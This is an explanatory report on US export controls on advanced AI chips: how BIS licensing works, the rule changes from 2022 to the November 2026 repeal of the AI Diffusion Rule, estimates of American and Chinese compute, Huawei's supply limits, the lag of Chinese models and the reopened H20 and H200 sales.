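# Export controls on advanced chips and data-centre deals as levers in US-China AI competition

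## What does the United States control, and how is an export approved?

Export controls require companies to get their government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States applies them to "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 those items have included AI chips, the specialised processors that supply most of the computing power, or compute, behind artificial intelligence. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and handles applications for export licences, which permit particular exports. China is the main target, but companies in nearly every country want the same chips, and the US government now also uses its approvals to bargain with other states over investment, security terms and political alignment.

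The official reasons for the controls are mostly military. According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the agency imposed the 2022 controls to keep certain foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced weapons modelling and AI. It expected those services to use AI for military planning and logistics, for autonomous systems in electronic warfare and radar, and for surveillance of citizens. Officials also wanted a broader lead in technology. Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, said in September 2022 that the country needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS.

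The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, also lists an industrial aim, which is to slow China's effort to build a chip industry that needs no foreign suppliers. The controls can work against this aim, because a Chinese company that cannot buy American chips has more reason to buy Chinese ones. Some people therefore favour selling China more chips to keep its companies dependent on American suppliers. Their opponents answer that such sales meet a need China cannot yet meet itself, and that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance.

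### What an AI chip does

An AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a list of operations that combine those numbers with the user's input. Most of the operations are multiplications and additions, and many do not depend on one another's results, so a machine can do them at the same time. A general-purpose processor has anywhere from a handful of powerful cores in a laptop to a hundred or more in a large server. An AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel.

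Training sets a model's weights. Developers feed data into the model, and an algorithm measures how good the outputs are and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved them. Repeating this over and over takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Suppose a training run takes 10^26 operations, a plausible figure for a very large model. One Nvidia H200, an American AI chip at the centre of several recent disputes, performs at best about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, so it would need about 1,600 years. A hundred thousand H200s could finish in about six days if they never had to wait for data or for one another. In practice they spend considerable time waiting, so the links between chips matter as well as the chips themselves.

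Running a finished model for users, called inference, takes far fewer operations per answer than training, but a popular service answers millions of people a day for as long as the model is in use. Inference also needs fast memory, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights repeatedly as it produces text. Advanced AI chips therefore come with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks layers of memory close to the processor. CSIS says HBM delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, compared with 25 gigabytes for conventional memory.

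### The supply chain and the reach of US law

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. The American firms Nvidia and AMD design the chips, and other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes mostly from South Korea. In 2023 SK Hynix held 53 per cent of the HBM market, Samsung 38 per cent and the American firm Micron 9 per cent. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon.

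American products are used at almost all of these stages. Engineers lay out chips with software from Synopsys and Cadence, two US companies, or from Siemens EDA, a German-American one. Chip factories use process tools from Lam Research and Applied Materials and inspection equipment from KLA. Even lithography depends on light sources from Cymer, in the United States. According to CSIS, the US government's strategy in 2022 was to block exports of advanced chips, then of the software and machines used to make them, and then of the components used to make those machines.

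The foreign direct product rule can extend US export regulations to sales between other countries, such as a sale by a Taiwanese factory to a buyer in Thailand. A foreign-made item is subject to the regulations if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment to make it, and if the rule covers both the item and its destination. In 2020 BIS extended the rule to any firm that used American technology to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. BIS later applied the same approach to advanced computing chips in general, and in 2024 to chipmaking equipment.

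Chinese chips can fall under the rule too. In May 2025 BIS warned industry that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking US export law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS had concluded that Huawei developed the Ascend line in violation of the controls.

Foreign companies have a strong reason to obey because BIS can cut them off from the American tools they use. The US government has also persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their own exports of chipmaking equipment, although the Congressional Research Service notes that the countries' controls and licensing still differ.

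### Total processing performance

BIS needs a way to tell a powerful AI chip from a lesser one, and its main measure is total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number it handles. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

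TPP of the H200 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The speed in this formula is the "dense" rate. It excludes the rate twice as high that manufacturers also advertise, which a chip reaches only when it can skip over zeros in the data. Multiplying by bit length makes results comparable across number formats. The H200 does about half as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is almost the same.

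The 2022 controls used a TPP threshold of 4,800, less than a third of the H200's score. TPP leaves out memory and the links between chips, so BIS has paired it with other tests at different times. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January 2026 rule that reopened some chip sales to China, sets separate ceilings on TPP, at 21,000, and on memory bandwidth.

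### Which sales need a licence

An exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. The regulations classify advanced AI chips as 3A090 and computers that contain them as 4A090. Since 19 November 2026 these items have needed a licence for China and the other countries on several BIS lists of concern, which include a number of Gulf states. They have also needed one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk that chips will be diverted to a buyer or use that the rules forbid. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, sets out the list. The requirement covers exports from the United States, shipments from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country.

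A licence is required anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations), which includes China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates this control to November 2023. Without it, a Beijing company could buy through a subsidiary in an uncontrolled country, and BIS cited credible public reports of Chinese companies doing so.

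BIS reviews some applications under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve, and others case by case, judging each on its merits against stated conditions. Under the January 2026 rule, an application to export H200s to a company in China can now get case-by-case review, but an application to send the same chips to that company's subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial.

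BIS also maintains the Entity List, which names companies and organisations that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to sell them controlled goods. The list's weakness is that it applies only to those it names. Huawei, which was on the list, sold its Honor business in November 2020 to a consortium with Chinese government backing. BIS never listed Honor, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Honor resumed licensing technology from American and other foreign firms.

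Some controlled shipments need no application because they fall under a licence exception, a standing permission for any exporter that meets its conditions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes three exceptions that BIS created for AI chips in January 2025, covering buyers in 18 allied countries, small amounts of computing power, and chips on their way through the manufacturing process. Only the manufacturing exception is still in force. In the five newly controlled countries, the November 2026 rule similarly lets exporters supply companies with US headquarters or a US parent without a licence if they report the shipments.

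### From application to decision

Suppose a server maker in California has an order for H200 servers from a Malaysian company that runs a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. No exception applies, so the server maker files a licence application through SNAP-R, BIS's online portal, describing the servers, the parties to the sale and the intended use. The review period starts when BIS registers the application. *Part 750*, BIS's regulation on licensing procedure, gives the deadlines in calendar days.

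BIS has nine days for an initial review, during which it can ask for missing information, return the application because the sale needs no licence, decide the matter alone, or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. Each has 30 days after receiving one to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and a department that recommends denial must give its reasons and their legal basis. If a department does not answer in time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

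The quality of these reviews depends on the information available to the reviewers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's data systems did not give the other departments easy access to all relevant information about the parties to a sale, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*.

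If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, a little-known interagency body. It can "make or break an international transaction worth billions of dollars", according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. Its chair hears the departments and decides within 14 days. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a more senior committee, which votes within 11 days. If the department still objects, it has five days to appeal to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, which also has 11 days, and then five more to appeal to the President. The regulation sets a 90-day limit for deciding an application or referring it to the President.

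An application can take much longer than 90 days without breaching that limit, because the clock stops for many reasons. It stops while the exporter answers questions or negotiates conditions. It can also stop while US officials check that the Malaysian company is real and reliable, or while the State Department seeks an assurance from the Malaysian government about how the company will use the chips. If BIS returns a faulty application and the exporter files again, the 90 days start again.

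A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. It usually also carries conditions, which the exporter must explain to the buyer. For H200 sales to China, these include tests by an independent US laboratory and know-your-customer checks, in which the data-centre operator screens the people who use its machines. A false statement in the application voids the licence from the day of issue. BIS can also revoke any licence without notice, which is a risk for a buyer planning a data centre around several deliveries.

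If BIS decides to refuse a licence, it must write to the exporter within five days to say that it intends to deny the licence, on what legal basis, and whether any changes would make it reconsider. The exporter has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS announces a change of mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the letter, and the exporter then has 45 days to appeal.

An exporter may also get no answer from BIS. If the Defense Department does not respond, it is treated as consenting, but the server maker still cannot ship until BIS issues a licence. In early 2025 the acting head of BIS asked to review licences and licensing procedures, and licensing officers put some applications on "hold". Nine export-control lawyers and advisers interviewed for Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) said BIS staff could not tell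 companies when the pause would end.

### From the 2022 controls to the November 2026 rule

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the controls, calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely". It also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments before a rule takes effect, so BIS can change export rules with immediate effect. The agency has rewritten the chip rules several times since 2022.

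Until October 2022, the government mostly targeted individual companies, above all Huawei, through the Entity List. BIS then restricted a class of technology for the whole of China. The first rule applied to chips that exceeded both a TPP threshold and a chip-to-chip link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower links that it could legally sell in China. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

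BIS closed that route in October 2023. It dropped the test of link speed, covered chips with a TPP as low as 1,600, and added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. The density test covered small chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. BIS also extended the restrictions to 43 more countries to stop China from buying through third parties. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around the new limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." That November, Nvidia announced another set of chips for China, including the H20, which had less processing power but fast memory and suited inference. BIS banned sales of advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in 2024, but did not require a licence for the H20 until 2025.

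Smuggling continued through all of this. CSIS cites investigative reports of bulk orders worth more than $100 million, some of them for complete servers. The next rule therefore took in the rest of the world. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and it required a licence for advanced AI chips to any destination. How easily a buyer could get the chips depended on which of three tiers its country was in:

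- Tier 1 held the United States and 18 close partners, whose companies needed no individual licences.
- Tier 2 held most of the world. Data centres there could win approval in advance and then receive chips without separate licences, and BIS presumed that it would approve them. There was a cap on the total computing power each company could place in each country.
- Tier 3 included China, Russia and North Korea, with a presumption of denial.

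The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning models whose weights are not published. BIS reasoned that any export of advanced models, or of the means to make them, raised the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer was a trusted company in an allied country. It also accepted that the benefits of AI would not spread unless such companies could buy chips in large quantities, and it designed the tiers to address both concerns. Chip companies and many US partners objected strongly.

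Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS said it would publish a formal repeal but did not do so for 18 months, so the text stayed in the regulations. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

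The confusion also affected controls older than the Diffusion Rule. The requirement based on a parent company's headquarters dated from 2023 and was meant to stop Chinese companies from buying through foreign subsidiaries. The Diffusion Rule had moved part of it to a different section of the regulations, so when BIS announced that it would stop enforcing that rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement.

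The purposes of the controls were changing in the same period. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for exports of American chips, models and software to countries that join "America's AI alliance". That month BIS lifted licence requirements on chip-design software for China, after the Chinese government agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*, a law firm's review of 2025 and the first half of 2026, found that the government had once used export controls mainly for national security but was increasingly using them as a tool of foreign policy.

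BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. Writing for investors, Gayed (2026) lists the deletions in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*: the country tiers and caps on computing power, the programme for approving data centres in advance, the exceptions for allies and for small amounts of computing power, and the control on model weights. BIS kept the manufacturing exception and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. An advanced chip made in Taiwan therefore stays under US jurisdiction wherever it goes, even where the buyer needs no licence. The same rule introduced the licence requirement for the five new countries and the first licence requirement for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on the day it was published, and BIS is accepting comments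 until 19 January 2027.

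## How much does access to chips decide who leads in AI?

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the chip controls are more about advanced AI systems, which need fast-growing amounts of compute to build, than about semiconductors. How well the controls work depends on what a developer has to give up when it cannot get enough chips.

### What a shortage hits first

AI developers use compute in three ways. They run experiments to test new designs, data and training methods on small models, and most of these ideas fail. They use the successful ideas in large training runs that produce a finished model. Then they serve that model to users and, increasingly, to agents, programs in which a model works through a long task on its own and may produce far more text than a chat answer.

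A chip shortage seldom prevents a large training run, because a developer can gather its chips in one place for a few weeks. According to *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research institute Epoch AI's directory of data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, older chips about as fast at arithmetic as the H200. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so the site could finish a run of 10^26 operations in two weeks at full speed. At a more realistic third of full speed, the run would take about six weeks and occupy the whole site.

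The shortage therefore first reduces experiments and service, and a company has some choice about which to cut. Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote a great deal of compute to next-generation research, while Alibaba's team used most of its own to meet its delivery commitments. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that month that Chinese technology leaders were playing down hopes of overtaking the United States. Cuts to experiments are the hardest to see from outside, because any effect appears many months later, as a weaker model.

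American companies are short of chips too, though they have many more than Chinese companies do. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that the largest US cloud companies say a lack of AI compute significantly limits how much demand they can meet.

### How much compute each country has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there. The estimate uses customs records and data on domestic production, which cover far more of the market than earlier counts of known sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for example, covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Counts of known sites are especially poor for China, where operators disclose little, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese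 figures in such data as lower bounds.

China's share is lower when measured by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. A separate estimate puts smuggling through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in China. Including smuggled chips at the median estimate would raise the Chinese share to around 8 per cent.

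The range is wide because the evidence on smuggling is indirect. Epoch AI drew on indictments and journalists' investigations. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Neither estimate counts the American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It projects a sixfold American advantage in 2027, which would rise to twelvefold if Washington cracked down on smuggling and remote access and withdrew its licences for H200 sales to China.

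National totals still overstate the gap between leading American and Chinese developers. Epoch AI found that the top AI laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute, and cloud companies rent out a good part of the American stock for other work. A Chinese developer with a large share of its country's smaller stock may therefore trail its American rival by less than seven to one.

The gap can also be expressed in time. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If installed compute grows at the same rate, a sevenfold gap equals about 2.8 doublings, or a little over two years, but Chinese models are far less than two years behind.

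### Why Chinese chipmakers cannot fill the gap

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 figure for Nvidia is 5.9 million, and Nvidia's chips are much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce under 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 per cent at the upper end of the uncertainty range. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

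High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on these numbers. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the US ban on sales took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the last of them to go into chips in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Huawei has responded by building one version of the Ascend 950 without it, for the part of inference that processes the user's input and depends less on fast memory. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows:

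| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips contain Chinese HBM. If Huawei had to rely on that memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even with very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, fewer than Nvidia will probably ship in 2026. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, add to the national total, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory.

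Manufacturing also limits China's supply of advanced chips. SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In February 2025 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported a yield close to 40 per cent for Huawei's latest AI chips, up from 20 per cent a year earlier.

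Huawei's designs also suggest that yield is a problem. The 910C contains two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 uses two of about 400. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies follows a simple formula:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. A defect rate that leaves 40 per cent of the larger dies working would leave about 58 per cent of the smaller ones working. Using smaller dies gives Huawei more usable dies from each wafer, but each has less room for arithmetic units.

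Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips at high speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a version with 8,192 chips is due at the end of 2026. Epoch AI considers connecting chips the area where Huawei competes best. However, Huawei has not published measurements of how fast distant chips in the larger system can exchange data.

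### How far Chinese models trail American ones

On one measure from December 2026, the best Chinese model is about three months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, because the index scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

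Raschka compared open models with closed ones. The result also works as a rough comparison of the two countries because the strongest Chinese models are mostly open-weight and the strongest American ones are closed.

Other researchers estimate a lag of two to ten months. The estimates differ partly because they measure the lag on different dates. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until a better open model appears. An average over many months avoids this problem. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, which combines many tests.

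The choice of tests makes a larger difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, which can also end up in its training data by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

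Headline indices can also mislead because a few skills may drive them. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on another Artificial Analysis index, the Intelligence Index, and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed just under five months, and coding accounted for much of the models' overall improvement. On 3 December, Raschka's count stood at 93 days.

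Some researchers measure the length of the tasks that a model can complete, going by how long a skilled person would need for them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. To turn that ratio into months, one multiplies the time in which task length doubles by the number of doublings:

5.5 months × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

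If progress speeds up and the doubling time falls, the same difference in ability converts to a shorter lag, even though the weaker model has not gained on the stronger one.

All of these figures are for models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Benchmark scores also don't measure how many people or agents a company can serve. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year but that the United States would keep its advantage in total compute, which it considered more important.

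### Did the controls cause the lag?

The lag has shrunk since late 2024, but this does not show whether tight controls work, because US policy changed direction over the same period. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal site that tracks scores on the Intelligence Index, shows the lag peaking at nearly ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released its V3 model, and falling to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. BIS tightened its rules into the spring of 2025, then relaxed several of them, and in January 2026 it reopened some chip sales to China.

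The controls may still have kept Chinese developers from catching up sooner. The developers had stocks of chips bought before each new rule, including H800s, and were also helped by smuggled and rented chips. More efficient methods, covered in a later section, let them do more with the chips they had.

A lack of chips cannot explain every lag. Few companies have better access to chips than Amazon, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it came out on 1 December 2026. Kimi, from a much smaller company under export controls, beat it by 14 points. Skill, research priorities and release timing evidently matter a lot too.

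Revenue may also help explain who leads. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the long-run contest depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue attracts the investment that pays for the next model. This explanation overlaps with chip access, because a company without enough chips to serve its customers will earn less and then have less to spend on chips.

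DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's experience with Huawei's chips supports this. According to Epoch AI, the company tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI reports that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

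Others in China are more optimistic. In August 2025 a Huawei executive, quoted in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, claimed that domestic chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. Huawei sells such chips itself, so the claim needs support from customers. Some has since appeared. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim alongside leaked remarks by Liang on Huawei's systems.

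The controls' effect on China's chip supply is much easier to establish than their effect on its models. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory that the United States has banned from export to China, and SMIC lacks chipmaking machines that the United States and its allies will not sell it. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s exported to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and supports the controls, attributes the American lead in computing power to innovation as well as export policy. Chinese models trail American ones by three to ten months, but nobody has shown how much of that gap is due to a lack of chips.

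### Do the controls spur Chinese chipmaking?

China wanted its own chip industry before the US imposed the export controls that critics blame for pushing it to build one. Its government set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year, both before the US measures against Huawei. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also dates China's work on its own chips to years before the current AI boom. American pressure on Chinese technology companies had begun by 2018, so not everything that happened before the October 2022 controls shows what China would have done without that pressure.

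The controls added customers for Huawei, since many Chinese AI companies now have to struggle with its software. Epoch AI describes how this could reinforce itself, as developers find faults in the software, Huawei fixes them, and the next developer has an easier time. It considers the process real but at an early stage.

More customers do not help much when a company already sells everything it can make. The Institute for Progress argues that restrictions on chipmaking equipment keep Huawei from producing at scale, and that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips in any case, for instance by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supports the first claim for the next few years. After that, as Chinese HBM production grows, the engineering experience Chinese companies are gaining now could matter more. An assessment made in 2026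 may therefore overstate how well the controls will work in the long run.

### What is a lead for?

The military argument is the oldest, but it is hard to say how much military advantage a few months' lead in AI models would bring. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that democracies need enough technological strength to deter aggression, but objects that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely explain how a small advantage in models becomes military domination, or why it should outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances.

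The number of chips a country has may matter more for economic gain than how its best model ranks. If two countries have equally good models but one has seven times the compute, that country can run far more AI. RAND expects this compute advantage to play an extraordinary role in economic change if the United States uses it well.

The value of a short lead also depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group treats this as the central disagreement in the debate over controls. If models soon build their successors without human help, a country that is a few months ahead and has more chips to run AI systems that do research could gain a permanent lead. If self-improvement takes effect gradually, a rival can catch up as it has before, and tighter controls may mainly hasten China's self-reliance.

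Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a lead can give developers time to work on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies should slow down so that work on controlling the systems can keep up, and that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Waiting makes sense for developers in democracies only if a less careful rival does not overtake them in the meantime. In the same essay, he therefore asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*) and called for action against smuggling and remote access. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated the international part of the plan as seeking coordination with China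 on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

The measured lag is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. A three-month lead allows a three-month delay before the rival catches up, or less if the rival is speeding up. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than any lead over China would allow, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

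Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the measures safety advocates propose would reduce it by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. If those figures are right, the United States can adopt testing and oversight and keep nearly all of its lead, so the case for still tighter controls has to rest on wanting a longer slowdown than these measures require, or on other aims.

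Opponents answer that trying to stay ahead makes the race more dangerous. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan also quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who said that Amodei accepts that the US will eventually need to cooperate with China but is trying to slow China down. Alex Amadori, who wants global limits on developing powerful AI, argues on the forum LessWrong that a coalition of democracies racing for the lead would still cut corners on safety. He adds that the side falling behind would have a reason to attack before it lost. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how, around 2022, concern about anyone misusing AI turned into a policy of slowing China.

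These critics have shown that Beijing resents the controls, but not that it would race less without them. China was already pursuing its own chips and models before the October 2022 controls. The controls may still make an agreement harder to reach if they seem permanent. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to get an agreement that binds both sides.

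## What happened when Washington reopened chip sales to China?

In the summer of 2025 the US government began letting Nvidia sell China chips that it had earlier withheld. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, while opponents argue that they give China computing power it cannot make for itself. Both effects require the chips to reach Chinese data centres, and few did because the Chinese government restricted what its own companies could buy.

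### The H20

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the October 2023 rules, has about 15 per cent of the H200's processing power but more than 80 per cent of its memory speed. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China by requiring a licence, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. The administration reversed itself that summer, and Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such chip sales to China, as Cameron (2026) recounts in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected: "We shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue."

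Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television in July 2025 that the United States wanted to sell Chinese developers enough chips to get them "addicted" to American technology. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but Chinese officials kept discouraging companies from buying them. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark had offended senior Chinese leaders. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to late October 2025.

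### A 25 per cent charge

In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The government would take a quarter of the proceeds. Huang told members of the House on 1 December 2026 that Trump had asked for 50 per cent and settled on 25 after Huang suggested 15. He added that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same share from sales of Blackwell, a newer family of chips that Nvidia still cannot sell to China.

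The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 25 per cent charge on H200 chips sold to China is instead an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the US government collects the tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The charge gives the government a financial reason to approve sales, and its rate is the same for low-risk and high-risk buyers. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang's testimony showed how far the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale". Trump has also said he has thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia, which would give it a further interest in the company's sales.

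### The January 2026 rule

BIS changed its licensing policy to match on 15 January 2026. The new rule does not mention the 25 per cent charge. It offers case-by-case review for chips with a TPP (total processing performance) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if the chips were already on sale in the United States and the users are in China or Macau. The manufacturers' specifications put the main chips on either side of those limits:

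| Chip | TPP (approx.) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| **Limit for case-by-case review** | **21,000** | **6,500** |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 |

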